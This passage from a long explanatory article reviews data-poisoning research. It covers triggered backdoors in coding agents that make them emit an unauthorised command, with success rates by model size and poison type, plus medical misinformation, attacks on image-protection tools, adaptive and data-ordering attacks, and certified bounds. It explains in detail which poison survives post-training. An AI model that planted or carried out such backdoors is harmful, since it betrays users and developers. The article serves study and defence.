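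One of the two triggers tested was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such a path could appear in a user's own request, so the attacker wouldn't need to do anything once the agent was in use.

The researchers also compared two kinds of poison. Demonstrations were invented transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant responded with the command. Statements were ordinary-looking technical documents that presented the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact. These are the results for statements after all post-training, averaged over three runs:

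| Model size | File path, one attempt | File path, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the figures for 32 attempts, which count a prompt as a success if the command appears at least once in those attempts. They argue that an agent in use would meet the trigger many times and that the attacker needs only one success. The single-attempt figures are a better guide to how often the attack would work on any one occasion. On a single attempt, the largest model still produced the command about half the time when a request contained one of the file paths.

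Success increased with model size for both triggers, but runs varied widely. With the file-path trigger and 32 attempts, success ranged from 24% to 84% across the three models with 1.7 billion weights. It varied less across the three largest models, from 88% to 97%.

Most of the models rarely produced the command straight after pretraining, because they had not yet learned the format of a conversation. For the largest model with the file-path trigger, the average success rate within 32 attempts was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Clean post-training therefore did not weaken this backdoor, and supervised fine-tuning made it easier to trigger.

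The controls strongly suggest that the poison caused the result. Models trained without poison never produced the command. Poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts without the trigger, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests. The trigger also worked as well with file paths that had not appeared in the training data, so the models had learned the general pattern.

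### Why statements worked better than demonstrations

After post-training, in the largest model with the file-path trigger, demonstrations had a success rate of only 3.2% within 32 attempts, compared with 92.7% for statements. With the rare string as the trigger, the rates were 0.0% and 10.5%. This is surprising because the demonstrations looked much more like the conversations in which the agent would later encounter the trigger than the statements did.

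Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a model a habit of responding in a certain way, which post-training can overwrite with better habits. They suggest that statements instead teach something the model treats as knowledge, which post-training on unrelated tasks does not address. They compare this to synthetic document fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on many documents that state a claim so that it treats the claim as true.

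The explanation is plausible, but the researchers measured only the models' behavior and did not look for a belief inside them. The statements also came in 50 writing styles and the demonstrations in 20, so the statements' greater variety may have helped. Demonstrations don't always fail. Zhang and colleagues used them to plant gibberish backdoors that survived post-training, perhaps because gibberish is easier to retain than one exact command.

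Statements are also harder to filter out because they read like ordinary technical writing. Another attack, *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026), removes an even more obvious clue, the secret prompt itself. According to Souly and colleagues, the attacker uses gradients to craft text that teaches a model how to respond to the prompt, which never appears in the training data.

### Do the two studies agree?

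Hu and colleagues also tested much smaller amounts of poison. Their results look very different from Souly and colleagues' at first, partly because the two groups counted documents of different lengths.

| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 13 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
| Pretraining data | Larger for larger models | 100 billion tokens in the main runs |
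| Behaviour | Gibberish | One unauthorised command |
| When tested | During and after pretraining | After each stage, including post-training |
| Smallest amount reported as working | 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens | 2,500 documents, about 500,000 tokens |
| Success with that amount | Clear at every size | 1.4% of prompts within 32 attempts, in one run |

The lowest poisoning rate in Hu and colleagues' main series was 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or 500,000 tokens. At that rate, they used ten times as many poisoned documents as Souly and colleagues needed, but nearly the same amount of text, because their documents averaged about 200 tokens and Souly and colleagues' averaged 1,680. Neither study shows whether documents or tokens are the better measure.

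The 1.4% is weak evidence of a working backdoor. With a single attempt, the rate was 0.07%. A model trained with 20 times as much poison had a slightly lower rate of 0.8% within 32 attempts, so differences this small are mostly chance. The model with the 1.4% rate did not produce the command on the same tasks without the trigger, but some of the other poisoned models produced it without the trigger on up to 1.0% of prompts within 32 attempts.

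In further runs, Hu and colleagues increased the data with the size of the model, as Souly and colleagues had done. With 250 documents, no model at any of the three sizes produced the command after post-training, so 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because these 250 documents were shorter, with only about 50,000 tokens in total, and had to teach a more specific behaviour.

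Results with 50,000 documents are harder to reconcile with either study's main finding. Within 32 attempts, the rare-string trigger succeeded on 20.8% of prompts in a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 40 billion tokens, but on only 0.8% in a model with 4 billion weights trained on 100 billion. The two rates should be similar if a fixed number of documents works equally well at every size, and the second should be higher if larger models are always easier to attack. But each rate comes from a single run, and in the main experiment the random seed alone could change the result severalfold.

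The studies also measured the effect of model size differently. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, every model trained on the same amount of clean text and poison, so only model size varied. The results suggest that larger models retain more of what they learn from the poison. But developers normally also add clean data when they build a larger model. Souly and colleagues tested that combination, though for a simpler behaviour and without realistic post-training.

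### Frontier models

Neither group tested a model close in size to the leading commercial ones. If 420,000 tokens were also enough in a pretraining set of 10 trillion, they would make up one token in 24 million, a poison rate almost 40 times lower than the lowest at which Souly and colleagues' attack worked. This possibility is worth taking seriously because the required amount barely changed over the range they tested, but their results don't show what would happen with a dataset that large.

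Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because attack success was still rising at the largest model size they tested. An earlier experiment gives this some support. According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, but Hubinger's team had planted them by fine-tuning finished models on large amounts of poison. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating attack, but saw no clear effect of size on the other three attacks.

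These experiments also left out some steps in commercial training, such as a stage that many developers now add between pretraining and post-training to give more weight to high-quality text. Hu and colleagues say that this stage's effect on poison is unknown. It could weaken a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues' clean training did, or strengthen it if the poison were in a source that the developer considered high quality.

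The behaviours were also simple. Producing gibberish takes no skill, and the unauthorised command was essentially the same text each time. An attacker might instead want a coding agent to insert a subtle flaw suited to each program it works on. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether such behaviours would survive post-training as well as a memorised command.

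### Medical misinformation

False medical claims in training data can harm anyone who asks the model about the subject, without needing a trigger, and the person who wrote them may not have meant to attack a model. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to a summary by the US health agency AHRQ. Misinformation in as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, a New York hospital system.

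This is the same share as in Zhang and colleagues' smallest effective gibberish attack, which made the model answer with gibberish when the trigger appeared. Alber and colleagues' poison had a different effect. It made harmful answers more likely, though the model may not have given them most of the time.

The fixed number of documents that Souly and colleagues found may not apply to misinformation. Clean text often contains correct statements about a drug or disease, which counteract the false ones, as the clean points counteracted the poison in the toy classifier. A false claim about a rare disease should therefore need less poison than one about a common disease, and the amount needed should grow if the developer adds more reliable medical text. The experiments described here did not test either prediction.

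Zhang and colleagues' attack on beliefs shows that a model can learn a false claim even when the truth is widely available. They poisoned 50 comparisons between products and 50 between facts. After post-training, their largest model answered that California is bigger than Texas and gave invented areas for both. The poison for all 100 comparisons totaled about 100 million tokens, or about a million for each if they were equally represented. They did not try smaller amounts for this attack, so the minimum could be much lower.

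This kind of poison is hard to find because a false medical claim can look like any other sentence in a medical article. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of the risks to health systems, describes it as impractical and prohibitively expensive for medical experts to screen whole training datasets.

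## Why can poison not adapt once training has begun?

A developer usually trains a model on a stored copy of the data. An attacker who posted a poisoned photograph can still edit or delete the original, but doing so does not change the copy. The attacker also cannot see what the model is learning, so they would not know what to edit.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, define the difference between static and adaptive attackers precisely. They write training as a series of steps:

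w_{t+1} = F(w_t, z_t)

Here w_t is the model's weights after t steps, z_t is the next example, and F is the rule for updating the weights, such as gradient descent. A static attacker chooses all the poison before the first step. An adaptive attacker, whom Bose and colleagues call "dynamic", can choose each poisoned z_t after seeing every set of weights up to w_t.

The attacker can design static poison using anything known before training, including the clean data and the behaviour of surrogate models, but not the weights that the victim's model takes on during training. Poison that arrives in stages is still static if the attacker fixed the whole schedule before training began.

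### Varied triggers and later versions

People also use "static" to describe triggers, which causes confusion. A static trigger is the same pattern in every poisoned example, such as the yellow square on the stop signs. Other backdoors, such as Wang and colleagues', use a trigger that varies from picture to picture, but their poison can still be static.

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses "dynamic" in two senses. It defines a static attack as one whose poison is in place before training and never changes, but it lists backdoors with varied triggers as "dynamic attacks", even though varying the trigger does not by itself make an attack respond to the victim model. The same category includes PoisonRec, which attacks recommender systems and repeatedly refines its poison using the target system's feedback.

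An attacker can't adapt poison during a training run but could add new poison before the next one. Developers often update a model by training it further on newly collected data, as they did between version 1.4 of the image generator Stable Diffusion and versions 1.5 and 2.1. An attacker could study one version and post different pictures before the developer collects data for the next. Those pictures would again be static poison, because they can't change once the new run begins, and the older pictures would still be in the developer's archive.

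The distinction between fixed and adaptive poison is less clear when updates are frequent. Bose and colleagues have in mind models that developers keep fine-tuning on user feedback. If developers update a model every hour and the attacker can query it between updates, the attacker can respond almost as well as someone who watches a single training run.

### What the attacker can't see

A static attacker has to commit to the poison without knowing several things that affect how it will work. Two of these are the model's starting weights and the way the examples are shuffled into batches, both of which, as Huang and colleagues point out, the victim's training program chooses at random. MetaPoison used staggered surrogates to prepare for many possible runs at once.

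The developer also chooses the architecture and the size of the training steps. Huang and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by crafting poison with one set of training settings and training the victims with others. Large changes to the step size or batch size lowered the success rate somewhat, but the attack still worked. The choice of surrogate mattered more. Poison crafted on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on other architectures, while poison crafted on VGG13, an older design, did much worse on ResNet20. An attacker who picked VGG13 would find this out only after the victim had finished training, if at all.

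The attacker also doesn't know what the developer will do to the data first. In the classifier with two class means, six poisons at +3 moved the boundary past the target input at 0.2. Suppose the trainer now clips every input to the range from −1.5 to 1.5. No clean example changes, because they all lie within that range, but each poison moves from +3 to 1.5. After k poisons, the boundary is at

b(k) = 1.25k / (50 + k)

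Six poisons now move it only to 0.134, so the attack fails. The attacker needed ten, which would move it to 0.208, because nine would move it only to 0.191. An adaptive attacker could notice the shortfall and add four more, but a static attacker can't because they have already handed over the data.

A static attacker who suspects clipping can place the poisons at 1.5 from the start, where they work with or without it. This takes four more poisons for the input at 0.2 and 55 more for the input at 0.8, which needs 89 poisons at 1.5 instead of 34 at +3. Submitting 89 at +3 would fail without clipping, because they would move the mean of class A past that of class B, and the classifier would then label the target input correctly.

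### The fading pull of a fitted example

The effect of static poison on the model changes during training, even though the poison itself doesn't. In the linear classifier with a trigger, a picture changed the weights a lot when the model got its label wrong and hardly at all when the model already gave that label a high probability. In general, an example's effect on the weights in logistic regression is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. This factor falls from 0.9 to 0.01 as p rises from 0.1 to 0.99, by which point the model has fitted the example.

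Most of the effect therefore comes early. Suppose that each time the model trains on a poisoned example, the example's score rises by exactly the amount of the pull, and no other example lowers it. Three visits then raise the probability from 0.1 to above 0.5, but raising it from there to 0.99 takes about another hundred. An attacker who could intervene would replace the example after the first few visits with one the model still got wrong, to keep the pull near 0.9. A static attacker can't, so the victim keeps training on an example that now has little effect.

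Poisoned examples lose influence as the model fits them, which matters for some attacks but not others. With a dirty-label backdoor, fitting the poison is nearly the same as learning the backdoor, so the influence fades because the attack has worked. With clean-label poison, the model can fit every poisoned example and still classify the target input correctly. This happened with Shafahi and colleagues' altered frog when the victim retrained every layer.

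An example the model has already fitted can still affect training. If clean examples push its probability back down to 0.5, its pull rises again to 0.5, so poison that stays in the training data is harder to unlearn. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the backdoors that faded did so after the researchers had switched to clean text, when no poison remained to counteract the clean examples.

### The trainer moves second

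The starting weights and the order of the data are a matter of luck, but a trainer who knows about an attack can choose a method that defeats it. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) studied this where the poisoners are people protecting themselves. They tested Fawkes, the photo-altering tool mentioned earlier, and a similar tool called LowKey. Both are meant to stop a facial recognition system built on the altered photos from recognising the same person in an unaltered photo. Fawkes had been downloaded 500,000 times by April 2021.

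Both tools turn photographs into adversarial examples, for which surrogate models compute features unlike those of the person's real face.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe the usual way of testing such tools as a one-round game. The user may make only small alterations to some photographs, the trainer builds a model from them, and the user wins if the model misidentifies a new, unaltered photograph. They argue that this leaves out the most important feature of the real situation, which is that the trainer keeps the photographs.

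They therefore define a game with many rounds. In each one, the user posts new photographs and the trainer may build a model from everything collected so far. Both can change their methods between rounds, but the user can't change photographs that the trainer already has. (The researchers call this game "dynamic", although the poison in it is static by Bose and colleagues' definition.)

If the trainer finds a method in round 10 that resists the alterations used in rounds 1 to 9, they can build a model from those nine rounds of photographs and ignore everything posted later. A better tool in round 11 doesn't help the user, because faces change slowly and a model that has seen someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race. To protect the user, the first alterations would have to work against every method the trainer might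 adopt for years afterwards.

### Testing Fawkes and LowKey

The researchers tested this on FaceScrub, a set of over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each test, they treated one celebrity as the user and altered all of that person's pictures in the training set. The model used a ready-made feature extractor and gave each new photograph the name on the stored picture with the most similar features. The figures are averages over 20 celebrities.

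The tools worked against WebFace, an ordinary extractor. The model misidentified protected users 55–77% of the time, depending on the tool, and everyone else 8% of the time.

The researchers then took the role of a trainer who adapts to the tools. Anyone could use Fawkes and LowKey, so the trainer could run them on other people's photographs to get pairs of altered and unaltered pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this for 265 of the celebrities and fine-tuned WebFace to recognise the same person in both versions. Protected users outside that group were then no harder to identify than anyone else. The trainer didn't need to know how the tools worked. This was easier than defending against evasion, where the attacker can respond to the improved model with new alterations.

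A trainer can learn to detect altered photographs in the same way. A detector trained on pictures of 25 people found 99.8% of the altered pictures of 20 others, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were altered. Detection could leave users worse off than if they had left their photographs unaltered, since the police might take an interest in people who try to avoid recognition.

Giving each user's copy of the tool its own secret randomness might stop the adaptive trainer, so that learning to resist one person's alterations doesn't help with another's. Neither tool did this, and the researchers describe it as an open problem.

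### The trainer who merely waits

Secret randomness wouldn't stop a trainer who knows nothing about the tools but switches to a better extractor when one appears. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested each tool against seven extractors that had not been trained to resist it.

| Tool and release date | Extractors it fooled | Extractors it did not fool |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3, July 2020 | WebFace, which was its own surrogate | All the others |
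| Fawkes 1.0, April 2021 | Most of the established ones, including its surrogate Celeb1M | MagFace (March 2021), CLIP |
| LowKey, January 2021 | All the established ones and MagFace | CLIP |

CLIP is a general image model that OpenAI released in January 2021, and the researchers adapted it to faces themselves. The adapted model misidentified LowKey's users 16% of the time, about twice its normal error rate.

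Only some of this is evidence about waiting. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, so that version failed against a model that already existed. The adapted CLIP is a better example. Fine-tuning CLIP on faces had removed most of its resistance to LowKey, and the researchers restored it by averaging the fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original. Other researchers had only recently published this technique, so LowKey's designers could hardly have prepared for it.

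A separate experiment measured the effect of time more directly, although it tested evasion rather than poisoning. The researchers altered ImageNet pictures to fool four models from 2015, then showed them to later models. A model from December 2015 correctly classified 8% of the altered pictures and 76% of the originals. A model from October 2020 correctly classified 57% of the altered pictures and 83% of the originals. The altered pictures had lost much of their effect in five years, but not all, and the decline was uneven from model to model.

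Updating Fawkes did not help people who had already used the old version. With Celeb1M, version 1.0 alone had raised the error rate to 100%, but the rate was only 6% when half of a user's pictures were altered with version 0.3 and half with 1.0. A single unaltered picture among the altered ones could also remove much of the protection. Most people had photographs online before these tools existed, so a trainer could ignore everything newer and still recognise them.

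A system can resist the tools without becoming less accurate for everyone else. The researchers ran MagFace first and used a more resistant model only when MagFace was unsure, which happened with fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone.

These tests used tidy, pre-cropped pictures and protected only one user at a time, which may have made the trainer's task easier than it would be in practice. The set-up also made it especially easy for the trainer to respond after the poison was fixed, because the stored photographs served only as examples for comparison. The trainer could replace the extractor and recompute the photographs' features without training anything on them.

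In evasion, unlike in poisoning, the attacker acts after the trainer has committed to a model. Someone who wears patterned glasses to confuse a camera can try another pair if the first fails.

### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists have since used similar tools against image generators. A forger can copy an artist's style by fine-tuning a generator such as Stable Diffusion on a few of the artist's pictures. The tool Glaze alters pictures so that the generator's encoder, which turns images into features, computes the features of a different style. *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced it, says that the tool is not a permanent solution, that future attacks could defeat it, and that forgers can still use older, unprotected work. People had downloaded the tool over 740,000 times by June 2023.

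*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 protected pictures by each of ten artists. They asked people to compare the results with imitations made from the same artists' unprotected work. If the protection had no effect, people would prefer the imitation made from protected work 50% of the time.

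Glaze did badly even before Hönig and colleagues tried to get around it. They used a common fine-tuning program that differed slightly from the one in Glaze's own evaluation, and people preferred the imitation from protected work 30% of the time. They calculated that Glaze's original results implied a rate of at most 10%. When they cleaned the pictures before fine-tuning, by adding random noise and running them through a standard upscaling program, the median preference rate rose above 40% for all three tools. Both steps used techniques older than the tools.

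The judges were paid online workers, because most artists the researchers approached did not want to take part. Protection also varied a lot among the ten artists, who are a small sample. But Glaze's history after the study closely follows the game with many rounds. Version 2.0 did not stop the researchers' methods, and version 2.1 was designed to do so. Every picture that artists had already posted with an earlier version was still as vulnerable as before.

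*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a more ambitious attack, meant to damage the generator for everyone who uses it, so that it draws a cat when someone asks for a dog. The attacker can post captioned pictures but has no access to the training run, and expects the developer's scraper to miss many of the pictures. Each poisoned picture therefore needs to have as large an effect as possible.

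The attacker starts with real pictures of dogs whose captions are strongly about dogs, and uses an open-source generator to make typical pictures of cats. Each dog picture is then changed slightly until its features match those of one of the cat pictures. This is feature collision again, with a correct caption in place of a correct label. The poisoned pictures all shift the model in the same direction, whereas ordinary dog pictures vary so much that their effects partly cancel out.

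With 50 poisoned pictures, 70–80% of attempts to draw the chosen subject failed, and with 200 poisoned pictures, more than 84% failed. A similar effect took about 1,000 pictures with plainly wrong captions. The damage also spread to related subjects. For example, poisoning "fantasy art" affected pictures of dragons.

These small numbers come from small training runs. Shan and colleagues either trained a model from scratch on a million pictures or updated an existing one with 100,000 new ones. When they added clean pictures related to the subject, the amount of poison needed rose in proportion, averaging about 2% of those pictures. About 0.1% of the 600 million pictures in LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used training set, have captions that mention dogs. If the same 2% applied there, poisoning "dog" would take around 12,000 pictures. Updates seem easier to attack. The existing models had already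 learned from nearly a million related pictures per subject, but about 100 poisoned ones were still enough, presumably because they competed mainly with the new data.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes what amounts to Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' adaptive trainer, used against artists' tools. The researchers ran the public tools to produce altered pictures and trained a model to recognise and remove the alterations. It detected 99.98% of the pictures altered by Nightshade and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. LightShed also restores altered pictures to a form that a model can learn from, so a developer can train on them instead of leaving them out, which might have suited the artist. By the time LightShed appeared, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times, according to Research in Germany's *Light in the darkness* (2025).

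### Attacks that need to work only once

A person who uses Fawkes needs it to work for many years against every model that anyone builds from their photographs. Most attackers need much less. Someone who wants a malicious app to get past a detector, for example, needs the poison to work only on the version in use that day.

Suppose a developer trains ten successive versions of a model, and poison has a 10% chance of working on each, independently of the others. The chance that it works on at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If a photo-protection tool has a 90% chance of working on each version, the chance that it works on all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Successive versions actually have a lot in common, which would bring the first figure closer to 10% and the second closer to 90%. Still, poison that is far too unreliable for protection can be good enough for an attack.

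An attacker can also keep the method secret. Fawkes and Glaze had to be public for ordinary people to use them, so trainers could generate as many altered pictures as they liked. A developer facing a single attacker with an unpublished method can't generate such examples, and may not know there is anything to look for.

Waiting for better models doesn't help against every kind of poison either. The newer extractors resisted Fawkes because the altered photographs still showed the right face under the right name, and only the older extractors misread the faint patterns. Feature collision should also stop working on newer extractors, since it exploits the flaws of particular ones. But in data poisoned with a dirty-label backdoor, the trigger actually predicts the attacker's label, so a better model should learn it at least as well. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with agents, the larger models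 produced the attacker's command more often.

In all these cases, a developer who discovers an attack can still remove the poison and train again, and the attacker can't alter what is already in the archive to prevent it. A company that wants to recognise a face may lose little by waiting a year, but retraining a malware detector comes too late for a user whose detector has already let a malicious app in.

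## How much does an attacker gain by responding during training?

A static attacker has to guess how a training run will go, while an adaptive attacker can watch it and respond. A two-step example shows how much this can help. Suppose a learner is estimating a quantity whose true value is 0. Its estimate starts at 0 and moves halfway to each new value. The first value is clean, and is +1 or −1 with equal chance, so the estimate moves to +0.5 or −0.5. The second value is poison, and the attacker can set it anywhere between −1 and +1. The attacker wants the final estimate to be as far from 0 as possible, in either direction.

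A static attacker has to choose the poison before seeing the first value, and can do no better than +1 or −1. If it chooses +1, the estimate ends at 0.75 when the first value was +1 and at 0.25 when it was −1, so the average distance from 0 is 0.50. An adaptive attacker sees the first step and chooses poison with the same sign, so the estimate always ends 0.75 from 0.

This advantage disappears if the attacker simply wants a high estimate, because +1 is then the best poison whatever the first value was. It also disappears if the attacker knows the first value in advance, because fixed poison can then reach 0.75 too. Responding helps only when the best poison depends on something the attacker couldn't predict. For a dirty-label backdoor it mostly doesn't, because a picture with the trigger and the attacker's label pushes the model in the direction the attacker wants throughout training. Fixed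 poison already plants such backdoors very reliably, so an adaptive attacker has little to gain.

### Learning from a stream

Researchers first studied these questions in online learning, where a model updates on each example as it arrives. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, attacked linear classifiers that learned from streams of 400 examples, such as emails or pictures of digits. The attacker could alter a limited number of examples. Their best attack lowered accuracy more than either of two simpler attacks did. One of these used Biggio and colleagues' method and put the poison at random positions in the stream, and the other only flipped labels.

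An example's position in the stream affects how much it influences the final model. In the two-step example, the last value contributes half of the final estimate and the one before it a quarter. When only the final model mattered and the learner's steps stayed the same size or shrank slowly, Wang and Chaudhuri's attacks mostly altered examples near the end of the stream. If the steps shrank quickly, the attacks altered examples near the start, because the later steps were too small to undo the damage.

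However, the attacker in this study knew the whole stream and its order, as well as the training method and its settings, and so could choose all the poison before training began. The study therefore measured the value of knowing the order rather than the value of responding during training. Someone who contributes to a shuffled dataset doesn't know the order.

*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) studies an attacker who responds during training. The attacker sees the current model and each example as it arrives, and can alter any example before the learner receives it. The attacker knows the learner's starting weights and update rule but not which examples will come next. At each step, the attacker uses the examples seen so far to generate a plausible future stream, plans a series of alterations to it, and carries out only the first. The attacker then plans again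 from the updated model.

In one test, the learner tracked the centres of two clusters of numbers. The centres started at −2 and +2, and clean data would have moved them to −1 and +1, but the attacker wanted them at −3 and +3. The score in the table combines the centres' distance from the attacker's target with the size of the alterations, added up over 500 steps with later steps counting for less. A lower score is better for the attacker.

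| Attacker | Cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Minimises the cost of the current step only | 3,372 |
| Plans ahead and replans at every step | 1,265 |
| Follows a policy learned before the attack | 1,267 |
| Knows the whole stream in advance | 1,256 |

The attacker who looked only at the current step could also see the model, but reduced the cost by only 7%. The attacker who planned ahead reduced it by 65%, because it made large alterations early on and then needed only small ones to hold the centres in place. In further tests on ten real datasets, the planning attacker matched one with full knowledge of the stream on all seven datasets where it could look 80 steps ahead. It did worse on the other three, where limited computing time allowed it to look only 20 steps ahead.

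An attacker who knows the whole stream can fix every alteration in advance, so the lowest cost in the table came from an attack that was effectively static. An attacker who did not know the future examples but could watch the run did almost as well. The test did not include a static attacker without that knowledge, who might have done quite well by moving every example outwards. Bose and colleagues cite both studies as showing that adaptive attacks can be more powerful than static ones. That is likely true, but neither study compares two attackers who know the same things beforehand and differ only in whether they can respond.

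### Recomputing the poison at every step

Responding during training may matter most in attacks on the overall accuracy of deep networks, where small amounts of static poison have achieved little. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, suspected that static poison does badly because the attacker has to prepare all of it at once. They compared static poison with attacks in which someone sends false gradients to the training program. Those attacks can easily ruin a model, but the attacker can recompute the gradients at every step.

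They therefore let a poisoner recompute at every step as well. The attacker calculates the gradient of some clean data at the victim's current weights and derives a harmful gradient from it. The attacker then searches for pictures whose gradient is as close as possible to the harmful one and adds them to the next batch. This search, called gradient inversion, comes from privacy research, where attackers use it to reconstruct private training pictures from their gradients. It resembles Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching, but it matches gradients at the victim's actual weights instead of at one surrogate's fixed weights.

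The researchers tried three harmful gradients on a small network learning CIFAR-10:

- One points in the opposite direction to the clean gradient, so that training raises the loss.
- One is at right angles to the clean gradient, to stall training.
- One stays close enough to the clean gradients to look like normal variation, but shifts every weight's update in a harmful direction.

When the attacker could send gradients directly, each of the three designs reduced accuracy to random guessing at a contamination rate of 1%. Poisoned pictures were less powerful. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the network has weights, so most possible gradients don't correspond to any picture. At a poison rate of 1%, the first two designs at most slowed training slightly, while the third made training collapse in three of four runs.

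That result was for plain gradient descent. With Adam, a common method that rescales each update, the network did not collapse. Its best accuracy was 67.1% without poison and 66.3% with 1% poison of the third design. With 20% poison, it reached 62.1%, but took 22 epochs to get there instead of 4. Developers usually train large models with Adam or something similar, so the collapse probably overstates the danger to those models. Keeping the best saved copy of the model also limited the damage, and the attack weakened when the poison had to stay close to real pictures.

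The attacker needs a lot of access: it must know the victim's training method and its weights at every step, have a separate set of similar data, and be able to add examples to every batch. It does not need to see the clean examples in the batch. These results suggest that responding helps a lot, but the comparison with static poison relies on other studies, which used different networks and data. A more direct test would be to save the poison from one run and add it, unchanged, to another.

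### Attacks that change only the order

An attacker who controls the order of the data may not need poisoned examples. In the two-step example, training on +1 and then −1 leaves the estimate at −0.25, and the reverse order leaves it at +0.25. With ten of each, putting all the +1s last brings the estimate to 0.998, although the average of the data is still 0.

The same thing happens in a neural network, but the effect of each swap is smaller. If a network with weights w trains on batch A and then on batch B, its weights become approximately

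w − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A

Here g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two batches at the starting weights, and H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on batch B. In the opposite order, the last term is η² H_A g_B. The order therefore affects the result only through a term proportional to the square of the step size, but an attacker can exploit this term repeatedly over thousands of batches.

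*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the attacker has tampered with part of the system that delivers data to the training program, such as the storage software or the code that picks random batches. In the black-box version, the attacker can't see the victim model but trains a surrogate on the same batches. After watching for one epoch, the attacker sorts the data by the surrogate's loss, for example from easiest to hardest. The ranges in this table cover all four ways of sorting that the paper compares.

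| Dataset | Random order | Whole batches reordered | Examples moved between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 78–80% | 26–31% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of pictures) | 76% | 51–54% | 18–31% |
| AG News (news articles) | 91% | 90–92% | 57–89% |

These figures are test accuracies for the best version of the model from each run. When the attacker moved examples between batches, the best version came from the first epoch, before the attack started. The image models' accuracy then fell almost to the level of random guessing. Reordering whole batches did much less damage, probably because each batch was still a random mixture. In one test, the researchers reordered the batches only in epoch 10, and accuracy was still 3% lower at epoch 100.

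Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors in this way. They computed the gradient of a batch of pictures with the trigger, then drew 300 random batches of clean pictures and used the one with the closest gradient. This goes beyond reordering, because some pictures appear more than once and others are left out. They trained a network normally on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs, then used ten such batches. The network then gave the attacker's label to 91% of pictures with a flag-like trigger when the attacker could see the model, and to 56% when the attacker relied on a surrogate. Ordinary poison achieved 99.7%. A different trigger, made of white lines, reached only 34% and 18%, compared with about 11% for an unattacked model.

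Both triggers altered 30% of the picture, and results for the flag varied widely depending on which label the attacker chose. Even so, the experiment shows that inspecting every training example can't rule out a backdoor if someone else controls how the program selects them. This attack isn't strictly data poisoning, because the attacker neither adds nor alters examples. It also requires access to the developer's systems, which a data contributor doesn't have.

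### Proving a limit on the damage

A certificate is a proof that no attack of a certain kind can do more than a stated amount of damage. Testing particular attacks can't prove this, because a better one might exist. Bose and colleagues give a certificate that covers an attacker who sees the model after every training step and may respond in any way. According to them, earlier certificates covered only attackers who fix their poison in advance.

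In their set-up, each new example has a fixed probability ε of being poison, and the attacker chooses the poison from a limited set, such as inputs below a certain size. Let d(w) be the damage when the model's weights are w, and w′ the weights after the next step. The proof needs a function λ that gives every possible model a score, such that for every w and every permitted poison

d(w) + E[λ(w′)] − λ(w) ≤ c

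where E is the average over the random choice of the next example. Now add this inequality up over a long training run. The score after each step cancels with the score before the next one, so only the first and last scores remain. Their effect on the average shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, provided the scores stay bounded. The long-run average damage is therefore at most c. The attacker's strategy makes no difference, because the inequality holds for every choice the attacker could make at every step.

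The learner that moves halfway to each value gives a simple example. Suppose that every clean value is 0, and that each value has a 10% chance of being poison between −1 and +1. The damage is the distance |e| of the estimate from 0. Let the score be 2|e|. After the next step, the distance is on average at most |e|/2 + 0.05, so the left side of the inequality is at most

|e| + (|e| + 0.1) − 2|e| = 0.1

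No attacker can keep the average error above 0.1. A static attacker who always submits +1 reaches that limit, so in this case an attacker gains nothing by responding during training.

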